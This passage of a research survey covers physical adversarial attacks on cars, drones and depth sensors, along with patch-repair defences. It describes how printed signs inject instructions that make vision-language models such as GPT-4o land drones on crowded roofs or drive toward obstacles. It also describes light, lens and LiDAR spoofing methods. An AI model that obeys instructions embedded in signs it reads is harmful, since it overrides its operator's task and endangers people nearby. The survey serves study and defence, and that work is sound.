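The patches also look less threatening when the distances are scaled up to a full-size car. With the camera in the earlier example and a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a patch 60 cm wide must be less than two metres away to cover 14% of the image. At five metres it covers about the same share as the QCar patches did at 0.90 metres, where they had almost no effect. If the effect depends on this share, such a patch would start to work only when the car was almost level with the sign.

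### Full-size tests outdoors

Larger printed patterns can work from much further away. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, which uses an image generator to design fake signs. One has a ghost where the word "STOP" should be, yet a detector classifies it as a stop sign. The team printed the signs as posters 60 cm across and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The attack succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate for the fake stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the rate for a fake 5 km/h sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

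DiffSign is an easier attack than a sticker on a real stop sign because the fake sign covers the whole poster, no genuine sign competes with it, and its overall shape and colours remain visible when fine detail is lost. The comparison with the QCar is therefore better evidence about the kind of attack than about outdoor conditions.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a hiding attack with a patch printed on an ordinary A4 sheet. The team filmed with a phone from inside a car as it approached a person wearing the sheet on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank but failed completely when it carried the patch, so covering the chest can't explain the result. The team tested only close range because it considered misses further away unlikely to cause much danger. But a car approaching a person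 already in view needs distance to brake, so those misses could be dangerous too.

### Tracking and braking distance

A car doesn't act on single frames. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) separates model-level tests, which measure only the detector's output, from system-level tests, which check whether a detection failure changes what the car does. Two mechanisms make the results differ.

The tracker typically starts a track after an object has appeared in H frames in a row and deletes the track after the object has been missing for R frames in a row. In Baidu's Apollo driving software, H is 4 and R is 6, while some researchers use an R of 40. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently each time. The chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. For 40 frames, it is about one in 750 million. An attack that hides the sign from the detector in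 most frames can therefore leave the track intact.

The other is braking distance. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², this comes to about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is closer than this. Hiding it only after that point is too late, because the car is already braking.

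Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run the sign. They printed stop signs carrying five attack patterns from earlier papers, filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres, and recorded how often each detector missed the sign in each distance band. They then dropped detections at those rates in a driving simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller drove the car at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Although the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames on average, none caused a stop-sign violation in ten simulated runs at each speed.

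The car needed about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. With the pattern aimed at YOLOv3, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away. Many of the misses were further away, where signs appear small and are hard to detect.

The team then redesigned the attacks to reflect how often a sign appears at each size in the car's camera. A car at constant speed records far more frames in which the sign is small than large, and the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attackers had given all sizes equal weight. The redesigned attacks used the realistic distribution and considered only distances at which the car could still stop. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 35 mph the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in every run. At 25 mph even a specially improved version succeeded in only 10% of runs, because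 a slower car can still stop at the short distances where the attack was weak.

The finding of zero violations did not hold under gentler braking. With braking of 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking has to start earlier, at distances where the attack worked well. The simulator also treated misses in different frames as independent, whereas real misses probably occur in consecutive frames, because neighbouring frames look alike. The tracker would then lose the object more easily than it did in the simulation.

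The third concerns pedestrians. An earlier team's adversarial T-shirt, without redesign, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. The rate depended heavily on speed and detector. With YOLOv5 it was 0% at 25 mph and 60% at 35 mph, and with YOLOv2 it was 20% and 100% at the same speeds. Redesigning the shirt raised the average to about 82%. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore showed that the stop-sign attacks they chose were badly designed for driving, and that better-designed ones can succeed despite the same tracker.

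### Later closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's movement changes what the camera records next. The results depend strongly on the parts of the system between the vision model and the brakes or steering wheel.

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated car that drove at 85 km/h and braked once its detector reported a stop sign with enough confidence. An attacker therefore only had to keep that confidence too low to trigger braking. The car stopped at a normal sign but drove past an attacked one, ending up about 15 metres further on.

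Some tests on wheeled vehicles with real cameras have used digital patches instead of printed ones. For *RACF* (2026), researchers drove a vehicle towards a stop sign while software pasted a patch over the sign in the camera image for up to three seconds. When the patch covered 90% or more of the sign, the vehicle always braked late or not at all. The researchers found that the share of the sign covered mattered most, so the test mainly shows the danger of hiding a sign, which an ordinary covering such as a bag could also do.

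*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports an attack with patches on a phone screen. The vehicle had instructions to go straight, and the attackers switched between patterns for left, straight and right. The left pattern turned the steering 20.5 degrees on average and 50 degrees at most. The right pattern turned it 10 to 13 degrees the other way, and the straight pattern brought it back to almost zero. A bright screen avoids the colour losses of printing and lets the attacker change the pattern as the vehicle reacts.

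Ordinary control software can block this kind of attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches in the CARLA simulator against three complete driving programs from a public competition. The attackers knew each program's vision model but not the code around it. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and speed. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, the program ignores them and steers for the target. Patches that made a car stop often worked across programs, but patches that made it steer off course had to mislead the model and also get around the controller and the GPS rule. The GPS rule doesn't prevent needless stops, which are dangerous on a fast road.

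Planners that turn camera images directly into a path also vary in how much patches affect them. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that simulated patches on recorded drives lowered the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, although digital attacks on the whole image harmed it substantially. Another planner, which had trained on altered images, lost 10.2% on one drive. The main danger was hitting something in front, and the patches never sent a car off the road or the wrong way down a lane.

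Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception errors can spread through planning and control and grow as they do. The closed-loop tests support this for systems with a direct path from image to action, but in cars with trackers or independent position checks, the later steps often removed the error.

### Four commercial cars

Tests on products began with *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which claims the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system. Printed signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving, but the test can't show whether other cars share the weakness.

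In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four of these five commercial cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team doesn't reveal which model it left out or which result belongs to which car. Two of the tested cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both.

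The team reproduced three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and optimised each on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They put the printed patches on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park, then drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The team tested six versions of the attack on five combinations of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 tests three times.

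Every run failed in 28 of the 30 tests and succeeded in the other two, both of which targeted stop-sign recognition in the car that handles both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. FTE, whose inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

With only three runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 63% even if all three fail, and as low as about 37% even if all three succeed. The consistent results make such values less likely, especially because each run gives the car many chances to find the sign. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, it counted all sales of the five brands, as if one model represented every car a brand sells.

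### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars acted as if the sign were there. Ordinary trackers usually drop an object from memory within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

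To defeat such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach. The team divides the approach into m stretches, each as long as the car travels in the time t that it needs to memorise a sign. If the sign is detectable from a distance d and the car's speed is v, then m = d / (vt). Let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in the stretches. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

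f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

while a fake sign needs to succeed only once, which has the probability

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

If each attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds in all five 3% of the time, and a fake sign succeeds in at least one 97% of the time. A study that reports average success over all frames would rate both attacks at 50%.

The team applied the formulas to outdoor recordings of printed signs. On the models the attacks were made for, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. On six unfamiliar models, the average for the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB also has a version that creates fake signs. On unfamiliar models, its success rate under the formula is 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides signs.

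Memory alone can't explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed completely against two of them had one. Differences between the vision models must matter too, but outsiders can't inspect them.

The team tested at 5 mph because that was the car park's speed limit, and this low speed probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a sign is detectable from 30 metres, the car needs one second to memorise it, and an attack has an 80% chance of hiding it during each one-second stretch. The attack succeeds only if it hides the sign in every stretch. At 5 mph there are about 13 stretches, and the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. At 30 mph there are about two, and it succeeds about 60% of the time. The same patches might therefore succeed more often on a road.

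Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that, because the car memorises signs, a defence against hiding has to restore the sign only long enough for the car to memorise it, while a defence against fake signs has to remove them in every stretch. If a recovery method created a false sign in clean images for up to a second, the car could also keep that sign in memory until it had passed the spot.

### An umbrella against consumer drones

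Drones that follow a person are vulnerable in a different way, because an attacker can exploit the feedback between camera and movement. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the size of the tracker's box constant. If the tracker locks onto a figure half as tall as the person, the drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies in to half the original distance.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this with printed umbrellas. They first tested four open-source trackers that the umbrellas had been designed to fool, carrying a drone towards an umbrella by hand to imitate what its control software would do. Some patterns contained smaller and smaller shapes, so that the tracker kept finding a smaller target as the drone approached. These patterns brought the drone to within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances, whereas patterns without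 the smaller shapes never did.

The team then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and never crashed, but it came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on six flights and within 6 metres on three. The DJI Neo crashed on six flights and the HoverAir on eight. Both normally follow at about 2 metres. The team suspects that these light drones lack the tracking checks that the larger one has.

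Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person and had also transferred best between the open-source trackers. Those trackers mostly worked normally with an ordinary umbrella, so covering the person was not enough to fool them. The exact success rates are uncertain because each drone was tested in only ten flights. Crouching so that the umbrella hid the whole body helped the attack.

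### Overstated danger or vulnerable products

A manufacturer could fairly conclude from these tests that laboratory results overstate the danger. Papers that report success per frame leave out the tracker, the braking distance and the memory. The stop-sign attacks that looked strong in such papers failed in nearly every test on commercial cars. On the QCar, much of the apparent effect came from covering the sign.

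An attacker, however, doesn't need a pattern that works on every car. They can rent one car, try a few printed signs on a quiet road and keep the one that works. That sign will probably also work on other cars with the same software. RP2 succeeded only 18.9% of the time on unfamiliar models in its inventors' tests. That result understated the danger to the owners of one commercial car, against which a version of RP2 succeeded in all three runs.

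The two positions are compatible, because the weakest product can be much more vulnerable than the average one. The harm also depends on what the product does with its output. The cars in the sign tests were meant to show the driver a sign, and the driver could still see the real one, whereas the drones flew themselves into the umbrella.

### The record of malicious attacks

Researchers staged all the attacks on commercial products described here. The teams behind the four-car and umbrella tests informed the manufacturers. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried one with harmful intent.

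Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, use the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and the collision of a self-driving Uber with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, to illustrate the limits of current vision systems. They do not attribute either accident to an attacker, and neither is evidence of a patch attack.

The published experiments also don't rule out that a malicious patch attack has happened, because they are not surveys of police reports, insurance claims or incident databases. A successful hiding attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, since a car that fails to stop at a stop sign leaves much the same traces whether a patch or an ordinary detection error caused the failure, and the attacker can take the patch away. Investigators would need the camera images from before the crash and a reason to look for a patch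 in them.

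## Experiments with light, sensor tampering, false depth and misleading signs

An attacker can corrupt what a machine perceives without a printed patch. Patterns in the scene can throw off distance estimates, tape or a scratch can distort the view through the lens, light can interfere with the sensor, and a sign can carry instructions to a model that reads text. A method that finds and repaints a patch needs a limited region that looks wrong and intact surroundings to fill it from, but many of these attacks leave neither.

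### Repeating patterns and false depth

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing the views through two lenses. A nearby object appears at clearly different horizontal positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. If the lenses are a distance B apart and the focal length is f pixels, an object whose position differs by d pixels is at the distance

Z = f · B / d

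To find d, the software takes each pixel x in the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025), which develops patches against stereo cameras, writes this search as

d*(x) = arg min_d C(x, d)

where the matching cost C is low when the two places look alike. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, C(x, d) is about equal to C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n, so several distances fit the images almost equally well. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lenses 12 cm apart and a wall 10 metres away, which gives a d of 12 pixels. If stripes on the wall repeat every 4 pixels, values of 8 and 16 also fit, and they put the wall at 15 or 7.5 metres.

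Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. The team also tested Intel's RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The neural networks had a similar weakness, although the team had not optimised the patterns against them.

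University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test with a real vehicle in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of the car seem closer than it was. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. That is 15 frames at 30 frames per second, while a tracker with Apollo's settings accepts a new object after four. Persistence over several frames, which protected cars against many hiding attacks, therefore offers little protection here. The braking test covers only obstacles that seem too close. An obstacle that seems too far away could be more dangerous, because the car might brake too late.

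The evidence on small patterns is mixed. The university reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but *DepthVanish* found that plain repetition inside a patch had almost no effect. A stereo model estimated the distance to such a patch as 7.1 metres when it was actually 7, so the paper then optimised the intervals in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) had more success with sharp patterns of repeated, hollow blocks. The repetition disrupts matching, and the hollow areas disrupt later steps that assume depth varies smoothly. These patterns also worked on models that were not used in the search for them.

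Stereo vision can also be fooled without repetition. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack with two strong lights. The software mistakes a bright spot in one image and a different bright spot in the other for the same object, and the false match makes an obstacle appear close to the camera. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with illusions such as flat artwork that looks three-dimensional. The illusions fooled depth estimation from one camera, two cameras and multiple views.

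Patch repair is poorly suited to repeating patterns. The Florida team warns that objects with regular stripes, such as fences, can cause the same error without an attacker. A defence that removed every regular pattern would therefore damage many clean images. It would also have to repaint both views consistently, because the system calculates depth by matching them. The invented texture would contain no information about the real distance.

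Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress wrong depths. For traditional algorithms, their software recognises repeated patterns and avoids selecting a wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves. Yao and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to choose between stereo depth and depth from a single image. Both approaches operate on the depth estimate and do not alter the image. If a defence only discards a wrong distance, the planner still needs the correct one from another source.

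### Tape, scratches and screens on the lens

Someone with brief access to a parked car can tamper with its optics. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 as "Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors". The attacker puts a specific kind of tape over a camera or LiDAR. Both sensors are accessible from outside the car, and owners rarely check them for tape. If the tape displaces the view, as the title suggests, objects could look normal but appear in the wrong place, and a patch finder would have nothing to remove.

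*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small scratch on the lens, combined with a bright light, can bias depth estimates. The scratch scatters the light across part of the image, so the fault may not appear until a lamp or the sun comes into view. Defending against this means checking the condition of the lens rather than looking for strange objects in the scene.

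*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, 2023) describes EvilEye, an attack that puts a transparent display in front of the lens. The attacker can change the displayed pattern to suit the object in view, and EvilEye succeeded significantly more often than earlier physical attacks.

Repair may work better against a fixed mark on the lens, because the mark stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. Software could find the mark by comparing frames, then fill it in with what the camera saw of that part of the scene a moment earlier or later. A display that changes its pattern, or a scratch whose glare moves with the light, would be harder to find. The filled area also remains a permanent blind spot that could hide a pedestrian, so the only complete remedy is to clean or replace the lens.

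### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one picture. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones preserve it in dark areas. This method, temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violated the assumption with a rapidly pulsing light. With two exposures, the attacked picture is

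I = H(X₁ + Q₁, X₂ + Q₂)

where X₁ and X₂ are the clean exposures, Q₁ and Q₂ the light that the pulses add, and H the camera's merging and later processing. A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, so the exposures remain consistent. A pulse may fall inside one exposure and miss the other, which makes them contradict each other. Depending on how H handles the contradiction, the picture can become brighter, lose contrast or even turn darker than it was without the added light. The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera, but no access to it and no knowledge of its software.

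The team tested seven cameras indoors, with a steady light of matching brightness and randomly timed flashes as controls. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under the steady light, and 24.9% were that much darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, the shares were 33.7% and 33.5%. Two other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures, and another lost contrast only in parts of the image.

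These percentages exaggerate the darkening because they use a lamp-lit scene as the baseline. In the paper's Wyze camera example, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. The scene without added light was already 84% darker than the steadily lit one and would have counted as extremely dark. The timing of the light clearly mattered, though, since the pulses made the Wyze camera turn on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials, while the controls did so in none of twenty.

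Merging exposures doesn't explain all of the effect either. On a Raspberry Pi camera that took single exposures, 27% to 30% of frames still lost at least half their brightness relative to the controls, though only 1% to 6% lost 80% or more. Strong pulses can evidently disturb any camera, but the worst failures occurred on cameras with HDR or similar processing.

Other light in the scene weakens the attack. The pulses changed the iPhone's median brightness value by about 60 units in darkness but only about 6 in a dimly lit room. In simulated daylight, the output changed by less than about 8% even at the closest range. The simulated effect also dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. The attack is therefore mainly a concern at night, when the light is close to the camera.

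Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was ahead, but it showed neither under the pulses. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare nearby.

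The control in the car test was a switched-off light, so the test can't separate the effect of pulsing from that of ordinary glare. The team also didn't test a moving car or observe openpilot's internal detections, so the software may still have detected the object but not drawn the path.

If the whole picture turns dark, inpainting has no distinct region to fill. It could fill in glare or dark bands, but only by guessing what they hide. The team's own defence acts before the camera merges the exposures. It compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference, drops any that deviates too much, and builds the picture from the others. This is better than inpainting because the remaining exposures contain real measurements of the scene.

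In simulated night scenes with three exposures, the defence found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. It reduced the median error in brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. The corruption was always in the longest exposure, which made the test easier. The prototype took about 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second, though the team hadn't optimised it. Only a manufacturer could build such a check into a commercial camera, because the separate exposures can't be accessed from outside. The team also suggests randomly shifting the capture times, which would make it harder for pulses to hit the same exposure repeatedly, but didn't test this.

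Some light attacks resemble patches more closely. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a real-time defence against lasers that create misleading patterns in camera images. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) attacks traffic-sign classifiers with infrared light. If such a pattern covers only part of a sign, finding and repairing the affected area could help.

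### False and missing LiDAR points

LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after a time t has travelled to the object and back at the speed of light c, so the object is at the distance

r = c · t / 2

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, so a return after 67 nanoseconds means a distance of 10 metres. An attacker who fires laser pulses into the sensor can create false returns, which produce points where there is no object. *GhostImage* (2020), an early paper on attacking cameras with visible light, describes this as considerably easier than its own attack, because the attacker can aim straight at the sensor without worrying about blocking the object of interest.

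Mirrors can mislead LiDAR without any electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, present them as a cheap alternative to laser equipment and custom-made objects. A mirror deflects the pulse, but the software calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. It may therefore place a reflected object behind the mirror, or record nothing where the mirror stands.

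Adding a camera doesn't always expose false LiDAR points. A camera detector's box shows an object's direction but not its distance, so it corresponds to a widening pyramid of space in front of the camera, known as a frustum. False points inside the frustum of a real car agree with the camera's box even if they are much nearer or farther than the car. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this frustum attack compromised six types of perception system, three using LiDAR alone and three combining it with a camera. Three specialised LiDAR defences failed to detect the attack.

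*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) finds that attacks on the camera alone have limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and identifies LiDAR as the critical sensor. It proposes a monitor that checks for disagreement between sensors. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, warns that attackers can exploit sensor redundancy, and simulates an attack that combines infrared light with LiDAR spoofing.

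Repairing the camera image does not help against LiDAR spoofing, because the camera image may be correct. A similar method for LiDAR would delete false points, but it could not restore points that a mirror has deflected, because the sensor never measured the surface they belong to.

### Signs with instructions for vision-language models

Researchers use vision-language models, which answer in text, to let drones and cars handle situations their designers did not foresee. Because these models can read signs, an attacker can use signs to give them instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs that change what the models decide. They assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software, but who knows the task and the operator's instructions to the model and can test signs on the model beforehand.

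The design has two stages. First, a separate language model proposes short phrases, and the team pastes each one into several images and checks whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The results go back to the language model, which uses them to propose better phrases. An optimisation program then searches for the phrase and colours that succeed on the most images:

max_π Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]

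Here f is the target model, p the operator's instructions, I_i an image and y_i the answer the attacker wants. π is the choice of phrase and colours, and g pastes the sign into the image. The term in brackets is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. Because g has the same masked form as the formula for an adversarial patch, the sign is mathematically a patch, but its effect depends mainly on what the words mean.

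The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, software called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. In the driving task, DriveLM had to choose an action from a car's camera images. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer, both on images not used to design the signs and in a test with a small robot car.

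| Test | GPT-4o without / with sign | InternVL without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% / 91.0% | 15.0% / 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% / 81.9% | 33.1% / 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% / 87.8% | 17.4% / 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% / 92.5% | 17.4% / 42.1% |

The paper's headline success rates, 81.8% for DriveLM and up to 95.5% for tracking, are for images the team had used to design the signs. The detailed tracking results show 92.0% and 92.5%. For landing, the paper gives 72.8%, while The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports 68.1%. In a flight simulator, where the drone's movement changed the camera's next view, the sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The rates for InternVL should be read with more caution because the model often gave the attacker's answer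 with no sign present, and on DriveLM the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

For the robot-car test, the team parked a second robot in the car's path, so the correct command was to stop. They printed signs telling the car to proceed and photographed the scene with the car's camera under different lighting and from different positions. Because the test used photographs, the rates count wrong commands, not collisions. The comparison without an attack had no sign, so the printed sheet could have had some effect regardless of its words. GPT-4o's written explanations make this unlikely to be the main cause. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe.

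The choice of words affected the success rate most. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but a poor phrase succeeded 6.3% of the time, signs with good phrases in plain colours 25.5%, and signs made with the full method 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand them.

Ordinary adversarial patches were much less effective. On another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, a patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. Burbano and colleagues suggest that a small patch has little influence on a model that considers the whole image and reasons step by step. But they didn't test their signs on LLaVA, so the difference may be due to the model as well as the type of attack.

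GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles. It could become dangerous as manufacturers give such models more control.

A text detector could find the attacker's sign and paint over it, but it would also find stop signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Removing all text would therefore cause many errors on clean images. In one example, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign instead of a real stop sign in the same scene. Deleting both signs would still leave the model without the instruction to stop.

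Burbano and colleagues propose three kinds of defence but tested none of them: filters for text in the image or for injected commands in the output, further training to make models resist such signs, and proofs adapted from patch defences. Requiring signs to prove their origin would work only among a fixed group of trusted people, not on a public street. The researchers conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the machine's surroundings and task. In the robot-car test, a separate obstacle check could have blocked the command to proceed, even without a way to tell whether the sign was genuine.

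## How recovery methods find and repair a patch

Most recovery methods rely on a patch covering only a limited part of the image. They search for a suspicious region, remove it and run the victim model again on the repaired image.

### The common sequence

*From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey, sorts patch defences into those that locate and remove the patch, those that transform or reconstruct the input, and those that modify or retrain the model. Most of the methods described here belong to the first group. A complete method of this kind begins by deciding whether an attack is present. If it finds one, it locates the patch and draws a mask M̂, which has the value 1 on every pixel to be removed and 0 elsewhere. It then puts some filling f in place of the masked pixels, which gives the repaired image

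x̂ = (1 − M̂) · x′ + M̂ · f

where x′ is the image from the camera. Finally, it runs the victim model on x̂ and passes the new output to the tracker or planner.

If the mask M̂ is too small, part of the pattern stays in the image and may still work, but if it is too large, the method deletes parts of the scene that the detector needs.

Many methods skip the initial decision. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, earlier recovery methods run their whole procedure on every input, which takes computing time and can damage clean images. The decision can also come at the end. *SpaNN* (2025), a forerunner of Saliuitl, describes a version of the older method Jedi that repairs every image and reports an attack if the repair changes the victim model's output. This version needs no separate detector, but it saves no computing time and raises a false alarm whenever repairing a clean image changes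 the output.

### Earlier cues for locating a patch

In 2018 most known patches looked like noise, so Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, searched for sharp changes in brightness. Their method, LGS, computes the gradient at each pixel from the horizontal and vertical changes,

‖∇x‖ = √[ (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² ]

and rescales the result to a value g between 0 and 1. It divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and selects those in which the average of g exceeds 0.1. Within these blocks it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, with negative results set to zero. With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the paper, every selected pixel whose g is above about 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, LGS therefore darkens busy regions more than it smooths them.

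LGS relies on the patch having stronger gradients than anything important in the scene. Foliage, gravel and the lettering on a sign can also exceed the gradient threshold, and LGS then darkens them. A plain grey square has strong gradients only along its edges, so LGS leaves most of it in place.

In *Segment and Complete* (SAC), Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed rule with a trained network, a U-Net that assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. They trained it on 55,000 attacked images per dataset, then further on patches optimised to fool it.

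The U-Net may miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. It assumes that the patch is a square s pixels wide and compares the U-Net's mask with every possible square of that size. If the mask and a square differ in at most a fraction γ of the square's s² pixels, SAC adds the whole square to the final mask. If the real patch is one of these squares, the final mask is guaranteed to cover all of it. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a γ of 0.2, the guarantee holds even if the U-Net gets 2,000 pixels wrong.

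A large γ can make the final mask too big. Even if the U-Net marks that patch perfectly, a square shifted sideways by 10 pixels also differs from it by only 2,000 pixels, so the final mask extends 10 pixels too far on each side. SAC therefore starts with a small γ and raises it until at least one square qualifies. The guarantee then holds only if the real patch qualifies at the value where the search stops. When the shape is unknown, SAC combines the completed mask with the U-Net's original one, but the guarantee no longer applies. The U-Net can also miss a patch entirely if the patch, such as a picture of a flower, looks unlike those in its training set.

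Entropy measures how varied the pixels in a region are. If p_k is the share of pixels at brightness level k, the entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) locates patches by their unusually high entropy. With 16 brightness levels, a window of uniform sky has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window that contains all levels equally often has 4 bits. Jedi computes an entropy map and keeps the values above a threshold based on clean images and the current image. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, turns the remaining fragments into a more complete mask. Because the method relies on high entropy, a crowd, a hedge or a patterned coat can trigger it, while a patch with large areas of flat colour may escape detection.

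Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, show a natural-looking patch that defeats the cues used by all three methods. Gradient smoothing removed lines elsewhere in the picture, the trained segmenter found nothing, and the entropy map did not separate the patch from its background. The team therefore looked for properties that don't depend on the patch's appearance. One is semantic independence, which means that the surroundings contain no information about the patch. PAD measures this using the mutual information between neighbouring windows A and B:

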